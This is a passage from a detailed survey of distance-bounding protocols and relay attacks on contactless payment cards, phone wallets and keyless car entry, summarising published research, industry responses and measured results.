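where x is the long-term key and ⊕ is exclusive-or applied bit by bit. If a is 0110 and x is 1011, then Z¹ is 1101. Either string alone looks random, but anyone who has both can combine 0110 and 1101 to recover 1011, the key. In each round of an ordinary session the card reveals one bit of the pair. An accomplice who is to answer every challenge needs both.

Reid and colleagues' design and the Swiss-Knife protocol, published by Kim and colleagues in 2008, both used this split. Swiss-Knife also ends with an authentication code computed over the challenges the card received. The code brings the thieves' chance of success in a mafia fraud back to 1/2 per round. It also prevents an attack on an earlier protocol, in which an attacker could flip a single challenge on its way to the card and see whether the reader still accepted the reply. If it did, the two strings agreed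 in that position, which revealed one bit of the key.

Putting the key into the timed replies creates a new danger, however, even for owners who never cheat. Peris-Lopez, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2018), in *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks*, point out that Swiss-Knife derives *a* from a random number that the card picks. If the card picks the same number again, *a* repeats, and somebody who listened to both sessions learns one bit of the key at each position where the two challenges differed. A repeat becomes more likely than not after about 300 sessions with 16-bit numbers, about 77,000 with 32 bits, and about five billion with 64 bits. Peris-Lopez and colleagues assume short numbers because cheap tags generate only 16 or 32 bits at a time, so the objection has little force for a phone or a security key.

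Noise tolerance is a harder problem. A verifier that accepts up to x wrong replies to allow for noise will also accept x deliberate mistakes. The owner can therefore give the accomplice strings with a few wrong bits, so that the accomplice passes but gets only a damaged key and can't tell which bits are wrong. *Optimal Proximity Proofs*, by Boureanu and Vaudenay, reports Hancke's observation that this defeats nearly all noise-tolerant protocols, including Swiss-Knife.

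The SKI protocols, which Boureanu, Vaudenay and a colleague had designed earlier, deal with this by leaking the key slowly and redundantly. In each session, the verifier's random choice determines which small fact about the key is leaked. That fact affects the replies in every round, so a few wrong bits cannot hide it. An accomplice who helps often enough collects enough facts to impersonate the owner. Boureanu and Vaudenay then combined ideas from SKI and a protocol by Fischlin and Onete to produce DB1, which needs far fewer rounds. Their comparison assumes noise in 5% of rounds and requires that fraud succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts and that an honest prover be rejected less than 1% of the time.

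| Protocol | Rounds against distance fraud | Against mafia fraud | Against terrorist fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKI | 84 | 48 | 181 |
| Fischlin and Onete | 84 | 84 | not comparable |
| DB1 | 14 | 14 | 54 |

Much of DB1's advantage comes from using three possible challenges and replies instead of two, so that a blind guess succeeds only a third of the time. For two-valued challenges, the same paper offers two protocols. DB2 resists terrorist fraud but is weaker than it could be against distance fraud, while DB3 is as strong as possible against distance and mafia fraud but does not protect against terrorist fraud.

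Slow leakage penalises only repeated cheating, because an owner who gets an accomplice's help once gives away only a fragment of the key. Avoine, Bultel and colleagues (2017), in *A Terrorist-fraud Resistant and Extractor-free Anonymous Distance-bounding Protocol*, do not rely on extracting the key. In their protocol, the accomplice can reuse the owner's help in later sessions, so an owner who helps once enables the accomplice to pose as the owner.

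Whether the key itself leaks or only its power, the defence deters only people who mind the leak. The finance director may trust the assistant completely, and a thief using somebody else's card has even less to lose. The defence also presupposes that the owner can read the strings. The framework by Avoine and colleagues distinguishes a white-box prover, who can see and alter what happens inside the device, from a black-box prover, who can only feed it messages and observe the answers. If a sealed chip never reveals either string, its owner can send the accomplice nothing beyond what a thief with access to the chip could extract. For approving payments, a device that does not reveal its secrets to its owner is probably more useful than a protocol that deters the owner from revealing them, although the owner can still lend out the whole device.

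### Borrowing a stranger's reply

A dishonest prover may not need a willing accomplice if an honest prover is near the verifier. In 2012 Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues named and defined this attack in *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols*. In distance hijacking, a dishonest prover exploits one or more honest parties to give the verifier false information about the prover's distance. In the basic case, a distant attacker hijacks Brands and Chaum's protocol by signing a timed exchange that somebody else carried out.

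They imagine a secure building with a mainframe that staff can reach wirelessly, but only from inside. The distance check is there in case an employee loses a smartcard. An attacker with a stolen card sits in a van in the car park, with an antenna strong enough to reach the terminal but no accomplice inside. The attacker waits for an ordinary employee to log in, lets that employee's card answer the timed challenges, and substitutes a final message signed with the stolen card. The mainframe then concludes that the attacker is inside the building. A defence that leaks the key would not deter this attacker, because the key belongs to somebody else and would leak only to the employee's card, which would ignore it.

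Cremers and colleagues found a hijacking attack on ten of the 19 protocols they examined. Those that closely followed Brands and Chaum's structure were vulnerable. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol and its relatives resisted the attack because each timed reply comes from a key that the prover shares with the verifier, so a neighbour with a different key produces different replies. But even Hancke and Kuhn's protocol may be open to hijacking if a second distance-bounding protocol is in use nearby, because a device running the other protocol can be induced to give matching replies.

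Putting the prover's name inside the commitment, before the timed part begins, stops the attack. The attacker cannot make a matching commitment under another name without knowing the secret bits, and the employee reveals those too late for the attacker to use them. This repair adds no messages and no cryptographic operations. Encrypting the untimed messages doesn't work, because the attacker can pose as a verifier to the honest employee, receive the employee's commitment over one encrypted channel and forward it over another. Mixing the prover's name directly into each reply fails if the attacker's name differs from the employee's in only a few bits, since the attacker can guess those bits and transmit over them with a stronger signal.

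An office where several people can approve payments is a natural setting for this attack. If the finance director's card goes missing, a colleague who is there with a different card should not make the director appear to be in the building.

### Proofs and what they assume

For years designers argued for a protocol by listing the attacks it resisted, which is why hijacking went unnoticed for so long. Cremers and colleagues instead classified attacks by whether the prover is honest, if not, whether anyone else is involved, and if so, whether any of the others are honest. The four resulting categories cover every attack that produces a false distance, whereas the older lists could leave some out. They also extended an existing mathematical model so that an attacker could overpower part of a radio message, and used it to produce computer-checked proofs that their repairs prevent the attacks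 they had found.

In one-bit exchanges, an attacker has at least one chance in two of passing each round. Boureanu and Vaudenay extended this lower bound to protocols that tolerate errors or use more than two possible challenges and replies. They also recast resistance to terrorist fraud as soundness, which requires that if people near the verifier can make it accept, then what they saw, perhaps over several sessions, contains enough information to pass again without the distant owner.

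Security proofs for these distance-bounding protocols need stronger cryptographic assumptions than earlier authors had realised. A pseudorandom function's output is guaranteed to look random only to somebody who doesn't have the key, but in a distance fraud the cheat is the token's owner, who does have it. Boureanu and colleagues constructed functions that meet the standard definition but fail when the owner picks a particular input. For instance, the two response strings can become identical, which lets the owner answer every challenge before it arrives. These contrived examples show a gap in the published arguments for Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, Swiss-Knife and others, but not a way to defeat a card that uses an ordinary hash function.

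The broadest comparison is *Security of distance-bounding* (Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, 2019), a survey that measures many protocols against the same list of security and complexity features. Its sixteen authors include Hancke, Kim, Boureanu and Vaudenay, so the inventors of rival designs agreed on how to compare them. Researchers found it harder to agree on terrorist fraud. In 2014 *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* called it an "exotic fraud" for which no solution yet existed, although the designers of SKI already had a proof that their protocol resisted it. Both positions are defensible, because they depend on how much help an owner may give and what counts as an advantage afterwards. Some formal definitions are so strict that protocols nobody can attack in practice fail them, and others exclude communication between the owner and the accomplice during the timed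 part, a restriction real attackers are unlikely to follow.

Formal models also tend to assume that a prover answers instantly or always takes the same time. Real cards vary in how long they take, and a difference of a few tens of nanoseconds changes the measured distance by metres. A proof can therefore be correct about the messages even though the device it describes is vulnerable to a relay attack.

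The same reservation applies to recent work. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (Jangid, Engelmann and Lin, 2026) uses Tamarin, an automated tool for checking protocols, to study how Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices reconnect to partners they already know. An eavesdropper who relays messages between a stranger's phone and a household's speaker can learn from the response whether the two belong together. The redesigned protocols add distance bounding, and in the Tamarin analysis, they prevent this attack. A test implementation reconnected in 80 to 125 milliseconds, provided that engineers can make the distance check fast enough, which the model assumes. The industry bodies for both technologies have acknowledged the findings.

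None of these proofs can rule out an attacker in the middle. If the attacker and the genuine card are both within the permitted distance, the verifier gets the same result as if the card had answered directly. Avoine and colleagues give the example of an enemy aircraft that answers a radar's identification signal by relaying it to a friendly aircraft within range. They suggest relying on distance bounding only where the permitted zone is small enough for somebody to notice an attack inside it. It is more reasonable to expect this at a desk than in an open-plan office.

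### Colluders and exact positions

Distance bounding establishes that something holding the key is within a set distance of the verifier. A more ambitious idea is to prove that somebody is at one exact spot and accept that position as the credential. In *Position Based Cryptography*, Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) compare this to customers trusting a bank teller because the teller is sitting behind the bank's bulletproof window. They prove that no protocol can securely verify a position in the standard model of cryptography.

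Two verifiers stand 100 metres apart on a straight line, and a prover claims to be at the midpoint. Each verifier sends a random number, timed so that both arrive at the midpoint together. The prover combines them and sends the result to both verifiers. Someone cheating alone from elsewhere on the line would receive one of the numbers too late to answer both verifiers on time.

Two cheats can pass this test by standing ten metres to either side of the midpoint, with nobody in between. The cheat on the left copies the left verifier's number as it passes and lets it travel on. The number reaches the cheat on the right just when an honest prover's answer would have passed that point. The cheat on the right already has the other number, so it computes the answer and sends it to the right-hand verifier, exactly on time. The cheat on the left does the same in the other direction. Adding verifiers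 doesn't help, because the cheats can add a colluder for each one. Harder calculations don't help either. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) restates the result as holding even if the verifiers rely on problems that nobody can feasibly solve.

The attack depends on copying and forwarding, and researchers have tried to restrict both. Chandran and colleagues obtained secure positioning by assuming that the verifiers broadcast so much data that colluders can keep only part of it. Their proof also had to limit what the colluders can compute together. *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* (Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2017) showed that removing this limit would mean solving a long-standing open problem in another field. Researchers also tried quantum signals, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Buhrman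 and colleagues proved that colluders can still defeat every such scheme if they share enough entanglement, a quantum link between particles that they would have to prepare in advance.

Chandran and colleagues' impossibility result does not rule out distance bounding, because it assumes that the honest prover has no secret that the two cheats on the line lack. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the prover has a key. Without it, the cheats could copy and forward the challenges at the speed of light and still not know which bits to send back. If both cheats have the key, however, the impossibility result applies again, and the verifier cannot tell a director at the terminal from an accomplice there who holds a copy of the director's key.

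## Payment cards and relayed taps, 2005 to 2026

A contactless card answers any compatible reader that powers it up. Its owner doesn't press anything and, for small purchases, doesn't enter a PIN. The card industry relied on the short range of the radio link, nominally about 10 cm, as a sign that the owner had chosen to pay. *PURE* (Coppola, Camurati and colleagues, 2024) states that the cardholder's proximity to the terminal "effectively acts as a transaction confirmation".

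Most card purchases in Britain now rely on this assumption. Contactless payments make up 76% of debit card and 64% of credit card transactions, according to figures from the trade body UK Finance cited by Mehr Nezhad, Hao and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*. Banks limit their exposure by asking for a PIN above a certain amount or after several consecutive taps.

Finextra's *Researchers raise contactless card security fears* records an early dispute about the short range of contactless cards. Researchers warned that it would not stop a determined eavesdropper. A UK Card Association spokesman replied that contactless fraud was extremely rare, and that an intruder could obtain only the card number and expiry date, which would not be enough to clone the card. The point about cloning was reasonable, but it does not apply to relay attacks, which use the genuine card.

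### Fifty metres, and a live till

*A Practical Relay Attack on ISO 14443 Proximity Cards* (Hancke, 2005) demonstrated a relay that cost less than £100 and made a reader accept a contactless card up to 50 metres away. Designers had tended to dismiss such attacks as too difficult and expensive for thieves. The relay delayed the card's answers by 15 to 20 microseconds, but the reader still accepted them. Light takes a third of a microsecond to travel 50 metres and back, so nearly all the delay came from the electronics. The test did not include an actual payment.

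Relay attacks also worked against chip cards that customers insert into a terminal, even though the owner has to hand over the card and type a PIN. Drimer and Murdoch (2007), in *Keep your enemies close*, carried out the old restaurant-and-jeweller fraud against Chip & PIN, the British version of EMV (the payment card specification named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa). With the consent of a merchant and a cardholder, they completed a purchase at a live shop terminal while the genuine card was in a counterfeit terminal. The BBC consumer programme *Watchdog* showed one of their demonstrations in February 2007.

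The PIN did not prevent this fraud, because the customer types it willingly and the card has no screen to show the real amount.

Drimer and Murdoch also tested how much delay the system would tolerate, using a handheld card reader of the kind banks issue for online banking. It still worked reliably when they added three seconds between each command and its reply. In that time, a signal could travel to a card 450,000 km away, farther than the Moon, and back.

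APACS, then the UK payments association, said it knew of no relay attacks on Chip & PIN. Drimer and Murdoch did not dispute this. They thought criminals had easier methods, such as stealing cards from the post. Card fraud was costing UK banks £428 million a year at the time.

### Up to 4.949 seconds to reply

The contactless standard, ISO 14443, left ample room for relays. When a card is activated, it tells the reader how long to wait for each reply before trying again or giving up. Hancke gives the formula

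T = (4,096 / 13,560,000) × 2ⁿ seconds

where 13,560,000 is the frequency of the reader's radio signal in hertz and n is a whole number from 0 to 14 that the card chooses. The last column of the table converts each waiting time into the greatest distance from which a reply could arrive in time, if the card needed no time to compute it.

| n | Waiting time | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 milliseconds | 45 km |
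| 4 (the default) | 4.8 milliseconds | 725 km |
| 14 | 4.949 seconds | 742,000 km |

The standard allows a long wait because some cards calculate slowly, and a reader that timed out too soon would reject honest customers. A card that needs more time during an exchange can make the reader extend the wait, up to the same maximum. As Avoine and colleagues recount, Hlaváč and Rosa pointed out in 2007 that this made the standard easy to abuse. The limit existed to keep a slow card and a reader synchronized, not to measure distance.

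Timing is stricter at the start, when the reader picks out one card from any others nearby. The card must reply after 86 or 91 microseconds, depending on the last bit the reader sent. The reader still accepted Hancke's late replies. The delay caused a problem only if a second card was in the reader's field, because the two sets of replies were no longer synchronized.

Card networks could have shortened the permitted delays. Drimer and Murdoch thought this worth preparing as an emergency measure, since thieves who had built their equipment around a generous limit would have to redesign it, but they did not think it would be enough. Each bit on a chip card's contacts lasts so long that an attacker with sensitive equipment could make up for about 11 km of distance by reading bits early and sending them late.

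### A distance check on a wire

They therefore built a distance-bounding defence, which they believed was the first working implementation of such a protocol. It adapted Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, in which a card answers each single-bit challenge with a bit from one of two prepared strings, to the electrical contacts of a chip card. A wire corrupts far fewer bits than a radio link, so the terminal could reject a card for a single wrong reply. With 64 rounds, thieves who had to guess would succeed about once in 99 million attempts.

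The terminal's side of the circuit ran at 200 MHz, so each clock tick lasted five nanoseconds, enough time for a signal to travel 1.5 metres. Drimer and Murdoch tested the design over connections of 0.3, 1 and 2 metres. On the shortest, the terminal missed the reply if it checked after 15 nanoseconds but read it correctly after 20. They calculated that an attacker with perfect equipment who exploited every weakness they could think of would still have to be within about six metres.

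The prototype implemented both the card and the terminal on one programmable chip, joined by a cable. It showed that the timing worked, but not that a bank could issue such cards cheaply. However, the card needed only two short registers, some control logic and a few new commands, and it could keep its slow clock. Most of the expense would be in the terminal.

The harder problem was deciding who would pay for the new check. Under UK practice at the time, customers were liable for fraudulent payments verified with their PIN, so banks had little reason to refuse cards or terminals that lacked it. In a separate article, *Chip & PIN (EMV) relay attacks*, Drimer and Murdoch objected that banks held customers responsible even though the system had no defence against a relay.

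Even a successful distance check would not settle a dispute, because the terminal does the timing and others have to trust its report. *Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments*, by Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues, states that a dishonest reader trivially breaks such protocols. An earlier paper by Chothia and Boureanu, *Making Contactless EMV Robust Against Rogue Readers* (2019), proposed adding protected hardware so that a bank would not have to trust the whole reader.

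### Mastercard's timed exchange

The card networks eventually added relay checks to their contactless specifications, but did not use the one-bit protocol from 2007. Each network has its own version of the EMV payment software, called a kernel, and Mastercard's has included a Relay Resistance Protocol since 2016. The protocol closely follows PaySafe, an academic design from 2015, and has four steps.

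1. The reader sends the card a random number and starts a clock.
2. The card returns a random number of its own, with three time estimates: the shortest and longest it should need to process the request, and how long the exchange should take.
3. The reader compares the measured time with the maximum the card has given. If the reply was in time, the payment continues.
4. If the reply was late, the reader tries again. After three late replies in a row, it stops the payment as a suspected relay.

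The card supplies its own time limit because some cards are slower than others. It also signs its timing estimates, since a thief who could alter them would ask for more time. The check runs only if both the card and the reader support it.

Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022), in *Practical EMV relay protection*, could not find a bank-issued card that supported the relay check, six years after it entered the specification. They knew of no commercial readers that supported it either, and bought a test card from a specialist supplier. There have been signs of progress since. The payment processor Galileo now lists a field for the check's data in the authorisation messages it handles, though only for Mastercard transactions (*Relay Resistance Protocol Data*). The data can therefore reach the companies that approve payments, but the listing doesn't show how many cards and terminals produce it.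 EMVCo, the consortium that maintains EMV, has also published a newer kernel meant to serve all the networks. Its features include mitigation of relay attacks, according to The Paypers' *EMVCo publishes specification for contactless and mobile payments*.

The published tests of Mastercard's check appear to disagree. Boureanu and colleagues implemented it and found it practical against relays of the size that researchers had demonstrated by then. Radu and colleagues, including two members of the earlier team, later found that they could sometimes get a relay past it. The earlier analysis had not varied the card's position, which turned out to matter a great deal.

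Because people hold cards at different distances and angles, Radu and colleagues timed their test card at six distances from the reader, between 5 and 31 mm, and five angles, with 20 measurements in each position. The card's first reply took 53 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 13, and the slowest took 79.62. When they relayed the card ten times, three of the replies arrived after 67.79, 74.70 and 77.05 milliseconds, all faster than the slowest genuine one.

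The card reader cannot distinguish a well-placed card behind a relay from a badly placed card with no relay. A stricter limit would catch the relay but would also reject payments from customers who held their cards slightly too far away. Requiring everyone to put the card in a fixed position would solve this, but Radu and colleagues dismissed it as unusable.

The result comes from one test card and ten trials, so it doesn't give a failure rate for cards in circulation. Mastercard welcomed the research, including the suggestion to time a lower-level exchange. The company told the researchers that newer cards would be faster and much harder to relay, and that the three tries also let customers correct a badly placed card.

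### Visa's identifier and the locked iPhone

Visa's approach compares identifiers instead of using a clock. For each transaction, the card sends a new random identifier when the reader first detects it, and later includes the same identifier in the signed payment data. If the two values differ, the reader rejects the payment. Visa assumed that a thief could not make a phone standing in for the card present the genuine card's identifier.

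Radu and colleagues defeated this proposal with a phone from which they had removed the manufacturer's software restrictions. Visa replied that it had intended to protect against unmodified phones. But the weakness is basic, because the identifier comes only from the card and nothing limits how long it takes to arrive. A relay that reproduces the identifier passes the check, however far away the card is.

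A phone normally asks for a fingerprint, face or passcode before it pays, which gives some evidence that its owner is present. Apple had made an exception for public transport so that passengers could tap through a ticket barrier without unlocking the phone. In the same study, Radu and colleagues used a relay to exploit this exception on iPhones with a Visa card, and made payments of up to £1,000 at ordinary shop readers while the phones stayed locked.

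The vulnerable combination lacked two safeguards found in other setups. With a Mastercard on the same iPhone, the researchers could relay payments only to other transport readers, because Mastercard authenticates the type of business requesting the money. A locked Samsung phone approved only payments of zero, and the transport company worked out the fare later.

Apple called the flaw serious but thought Visa was responsible for checking whether the phone's owner had been verified. Visa noted that only Apple Pay was affected, suggested Apple was best placed to fix it, and said its own fraud checks would eventually stop such an attack. The researchers had made several large payments from one card without being blocked. Neither company had fixed the problem when the study appeared, and the researchers advised owners to turn off the transport feature for Visa cards.

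Unlocking a phone doesn't always protect its owner either. Coppola and colleagues point out that card terminals treat an unlocked phone as proof of identity, so the usual contactless limit doesn't apply. A customer who unlocks a phone at a fraudulent terminal could lose up to the card's daily or monthly limit.

### Moving the clock closer to the radio

Radu and colleagues traced much of the timing variation to the layer where Mastercard runs its check, because the payment application handles the message only after several lower layers have processed it. In the earlier exchange that selects a card, the test card's reply times had a standard deviation of only 0.91 microseconds, wherever the card was placed.

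They therefore proposed L1RP, which moves the exchange of random numbers down to this level and has the card sign both numbers later, along with the payment. In 30 trials of a prototype, the exchange took an average of 1,116 microseconds, with a standard deviation of 2.3 microseconds. They also used the Tamarin tool to prove that if a card and reader both support the check, an attacker cannot trick them into skipping it.

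The researchers report in *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments* that Mastercard and EMVCo have since accepted the design. Ioana Boureanu became project lead and editor of an amendment to ISO 14443. According to the researchers' *ISO/IEC Standardisation work*, the amendment partly adopts their protection. ISO (2026) released a five-page final draft, "Relay attack protection mechanisms", on May 27. The amendment covers the communication standard underneath EMV, so door passes and other contactless systems could use it too, but only once it is built into their cards and readers.

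### Ghost Tap

Criminals have started to relay payments between phones. Hackster's *"Ghost Tap" Relay Attack Makes NFC Payment Fraud Not-So "Near" Field Any More* reports on one such fraud, which the security company ThreatFabric named "Ghost Tap" and describes as a new way to take money from stolen cards that criminals have linked to Google Pay or Apple Pay. The receiving phone can be anywhere in the world. ThreatFabric found criminals using the method and promoting it on underground forums. This is evidence that relay fraud now happens outside laboratories and television demonstrations, but it doesn't show how many people have lost money.

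In this fraud, a criminal has already registered the stolen card on a phone that they can unlock at will. That phone answers the shop's terminal, rather than a device in an unsuspecting customer's pocket as in the restaurant fraud. The fingerprint or passcode check correctly confirms that the phone's user is present, but that user is the criminal. A bank's best chance to prevent this is when someone asks to add the card to a new phone, though a one-time code would be weak protection at that point.

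A timed check could still help at the till. If the two phones are on opposite sides of the world, 20,000 km apart, a signal needs at least 133 milliseconds to get there and back, not counting processing time on either phone. The slowest direct reply from Radu and colleagues' test card took 79.62 milliseconds, so even a loose limit based on that card would expose the relay.

### Slow relays and fast ones

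A relay across a street can be far quicker. Hancke's 2005 relay added at most 20 microseconds, less than one six-hundredth of the standard deviation in the test card's first reply time. Mastercard's check could not detect that delay. L1RP might, since its reply times varied by only a few microseconds, but each extra microsecond it allows would still let the card be up to 150 metres farther away.

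Radu and colleagues designed L1RP to stop relays made from ordinary phones and similar equipment, and explicitly left out relays that use specially built hardware to forward the radio signal itself. They said nobody had yet demonstrated this second kind against payment cards' radio system, though researchers had done so with car keys. Coppola and colleagues consider this kind of relay a realistic threat and compare how far the two types could reach under each check. Their own design, PURE, uses ultra-wideband radio.

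| Check | Timing uncertainty | Reach of a relay through phone software | Reach of a relay that forwards the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard's | milliseconds | kilometres | about 100 km |
| L1RP | microseconds | none | kilometres |
| PURE | nanoseconds | none | 50 cm |

These are rough estimates of how far a relay could reach without each clock detecting it, not distances over which anyone has carried out a fraud. They show why a coarse time limit catches slow relays but misses fast ones.

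In tests on smartphones, PURE added 41 milliseconds to a payment that already took about 630. It needs an ultra-wideband radio in both the payment device and the terminal. Many recent phones have one, but ordinary plastic cards do not.

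## Car keys, phones and ultra-wideband ranging, 2011 to 2026

Like the card industry, carmakers relied on short range. A driver with a passive keyless system leaves the key in a pocket, pulls the door handle and presses a start button. The car sends a low-frequency radio signal that a key can normally pick up only within a metre or two. The key answers a cryptographic challenge on a higher frequency, which carries up to 100 metres. A correct answer proves that the genuine key received the signal, and carmakers took this as proof that the key was beside the car.

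### Ten keyless systems

Francillon, Danev and Capkun tested that assumption in *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (2011), using ten systems from eight manufacturers, nine of them in cars and one sold as an add-on. They forwarded only the car's short-range signal, because the key's answer could reach the car without help. In every system, this made the key send the messages that unlock the doors and start the engine. The attack worked over cables of up to 60 metres and over a 30-metre radio link. It could also reach a key in somebody's pocket from up to eight metres away, so thieves would not have to brush past the owner. The equipment cost between $100 and $1,000.

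The cars limited how long they waited for the key's response, but the limits were loose. The strictest car allowed an extra 35 microseconds, in which light travels about 10 km, and the most lenient allowed at least 10 milliseconds. The 30-metre radio relay added only 0.12 microseconds. Manufacturers could not tighten the limits enough to detect the relay, because even the most consistent key's response time varied by 11 microseconds, about 90 times the relay's delay.

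None of the cars stopped its engine when the key went out of range, because stopping in traffic would be dangerous and a key with a flat battery would also stop responding. The thefts would also leave little evidence, since an entry log would correctly show that the owner's genuine key had opened the car. A company that used a log of nearby devices to show who had approved a payment would have the same problem in a dispute.

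Owners could protect themselves by keeping the key in a shielded case or removing its battery. Francillon and colleagues also suggested a software change that would turn passive entry off when the owner pressed the lock button, until the owner pressed unlock. For a lasting fix that kept the convenience of passive entry, they proposed distance bounding.

### Phones as keys

Carmakers later let drivers use a phone as the key over Bluetooth. *Technical Advisory* (Khan, 2022) describes how the security consultancy NCC Group unlocked and operated a 2020 Tesla Model 3 while the authorised iPhone was about 25 metres away at the far end of a house, out of Bluetooth range. Tesla's system used the phone's signal strength and the time it took to answer a cryptographic challenge to estimate its distance.

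Earlier Bluetooth relays added enough delay for a time limit to detect them, and they could not forward encrypted connections. NCC Group's relay forwarded encrypted packets without reading them and added as little as 8 milliseconds. The phone and the car typically exchanged messages once every 30 milliseconds or more, so the added delay was within the normal variation in timing. The attack still worked when the testers added another 80 milliseconds. Light could travel to a phone 12,000 km away and back in that time, although NCC Group did not try a relay over the internet.

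Tesla replied that relay attacks were "a known limitation" of passive entry. Khan recommended that drivers turn on PIN to Drive, which makes them enter a code in the car. Computing's *Tesla cars can be unlocked using inexpensive Bluetooth devices, researchers warn* reports that the researchers repeated the attack on a 2021 Model Y.

A companion notice, Fernick's *Technical Advisory* (2022), extends the finding beyond Tesla to any product that treats a Bluetooth connection as proof that a device is near, including office doors and laptops that stay unlocked beside a phone. Some passkey sign-ins also use Bluetooth to check that a phone is close. NCC Group's *Technical Advisory* on Kevo, a brand of home door lock, adds that those locks did not encrypt the Bluetooth link.

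The Bluetooth Special Interest Group (SIG), the industry body that maintains the standard, told NCC Group that relays were a known risk and that more accurate ranging (measuring distance by radio) was on the way. One of the SIG's specifications already warned that Bluetooth proximity should not be "the only protection of valuable assets", but Fernick found that the SIG's blog regularly promoted products that used Bluetooth proximity to guard cars and buildings.

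Fernick proposed that developers measure the signal's travel time or require the owner to do something on the phone before the door opens. The second remedy adds the proof of presence that passive entry lacks. A phone in a pocket will respond to a relayed signal without its owner noticing, but an owner who isn't trying to open the car has no reason to press "unlock".

### Counting the cars that resist

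ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, has tested keyless cars with relay equipment since 2016. In an early list of results, ADAC (2023) rated only 24 of 501 cars as well protected. All 24 measured distance with ultra-wideband (UWB) radio. Another 37 had keys with a motion sensor that switches the key off after it lies still for a while. ADAC considered these cars only moderately protected, because thieves can act before the key switches off.

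The figures published in 2026 are inconsistent. According to the headline of ADAC's *Zehn Jahre Keyless-Test*, issued in August, almost half of more than 850 tested vehicles can still be opened illegally. Autorevue's *Keyless Go* (2026), an Austrian report on the same tests, says about 30% still need improvement. Help Net Security's *Thieves can pull off keyless car theft in under a minute* cites ADAC as saying that about 15% of more than 800 vehicles are adequately protected.

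At most 61 of the first 501 cars had any protection. Even if all of the roughly 350 cars tested since had been protected, the share across all 850 would be about 48%. Autorevue's 70% therefore cannot be a running total unless ADAC has reclassified older cars, and even the headline's figure of slightly more than half is hard to reach. These figures may describe newer models, while the 15% figure could be a total since 2016. Protection has clearly improved, but the numbers don't establish what share of cars on the road have it.

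Theft data are also hard to interpret. Help Net Security cites the Dutch vehicle crime bureau's finding that 59% of the passenger cars stolen in the Netherlands in 2025 had keyless entry. This figure does not measure how many cars were stolen by relaying the key's signal, because some thieves instead program a new key through the car's diagnostic port. Judging whether keyless entry raises the risk of theft would also require knowing how common it is among all Dutch cars.

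### Measuring the travel time

According to Autorevue, Jaguar Land Rover introduced the first keyless cars protected by ultra-wideband (UWB) in 2018, and the Volkswagen group followed in 2019. UWB's short pulses allow precise timing. In the simplest method, as in distance bounding, one device times a signal's round trip, subtracts the other device's processing time and converts the rest into a distance. But here the second device measures and reports its processing time, so the first does not have to assume a value.

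The clocks in the two devices run at slightly different speeds. A difference of ten parts per million over a reply time of 300,000 nanoseconds amounts to 3 nanoseconds, which changes the result by 45 cm. Many systems therefore send a third message, so that each device times a round trip of its own. Leu, Camurati and colleagues (2021), in *Ghost Peak*, give the approximate calculation as

d = c × (T_round1 + T_round2 − T_reply1 − T_reply2) / 4

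where c is the speed of light, each T_round is a round trip that one device measured, and each T_reply is the time that the other took to respond. With round trips of 300,020 and 400,020 nanoseconds and reply times of 300,000 and 400,000, the result is three metres.

The calculation is correct only if both devices report their times accurately. In the simple method, a device that overstates its reply time by 80 nanoseconds seems 12 metres nearer than it is. Brands and Chaum's protocol required an almost instant reply to each bit, so a dishonest prover had no reply time to falsify. This kind of UWB ranging is meant to stop thieves when both the owner and the car can be trusted. If a company wants to stop its own finance director from faking a location, the director must not be able to alter what the phone's ranging chip reports.

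Even when both devices follow the protocol, a thief can try to send a counterfeit message ahead of the real one. IEEE 802.15.4z, the UWB ranging standard adopted in 2020, protects against this with a secret pulse sequence. Both devices use a shared 128-bit key and a counter to generate 4,096 positive and negative pulses, and the receiver times the message by the arrival of that pattern. A thief without the key cannot send the pattern early, and an old recording is useless because the pattern changes with every message. Each pulse lasts about two nanoseconds, so even a thief who could react partway through one would shorten the measured distance by less than 60 cm.

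The standard has two versions. The low-rate version sends fewer, stronger pulses that the receiver can detect individually. The high-rate version sends many weaker pulses, about 16 nanoseconds apart, which the receiver usually has to process as a group. Leu and colleagues consider it easy to show that the low-rate version is secure, but regard the security of the high-rate version as an open question.

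Phone makers chose the high-rate version of UWB. By 2021 Apple had put its U1 chip into iPhones from the iPhone 11 onwards, the Apple Watch, the HomePod mini speaker and the AirTag tracker, while some Samsung phones contained chips from NXP. The Car Connectivity Consortium's Digital Key 3.0 standard combines UWB with Bluetooth so that a phone can act as a passive car key, and BMW and Genesis announced cars with UWB phone keys. FiRa, an industry consortium promoting UWB ranging, considered the high-rate version suitable for security-critical uses, and manufacturers planned to use UWB for home locks and contactless payments. Volkswagen appears to have chosen low-rate chips for its keyless cars.

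### Ghost Peak

A receiver has to time the signal that travels straight from the phone to the car, which may not be the strongest one it picks up. If the phone is in the owner's back pocket, their body weakens the direct signal, while a copy that bounces off a wall arrives later and may be stronger. Timing that copy would make the phone seem too far away and leave the owner locked out. The receiver therefore compares the incoming signal with the secret pattern, finds the strongest match, and searches the moments just before it for a fainter match that could be the direct signal.

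This search creates the weakness because a faint match only has to stand out from the noise, while producing a strong one requires the key. Interference that overlaps a genuine message will occasionally resemble the pattern enough to produce a small false peak ahead of the real one. If the receiver accepts the false peak as the direct path, it underestimates the distance. A stricter threshold would reject more false peaks, but also more genuine signals from phones in pockets.

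Leu and colleagues showed that this happens in real products. They placed pairs of devices 5 to 15 metres apart indoors and interfered with the ranging messages using about $65 of off-the-shelf parts, without knowing any cryptographic keys. Without interference, measurements were accurate to within 10 to 20 cm. The table gives the largest reduction in measured distance and the share of measurements that were clearly too short.

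| Devices | Largest reduction | Shortened measurements |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone and HomePod mini | 9.01 m | 2.10% |
| Two iPhones | 12.45 m | 4.08% |
| AirTag and iPhone | 9.09 m | 4.25% |
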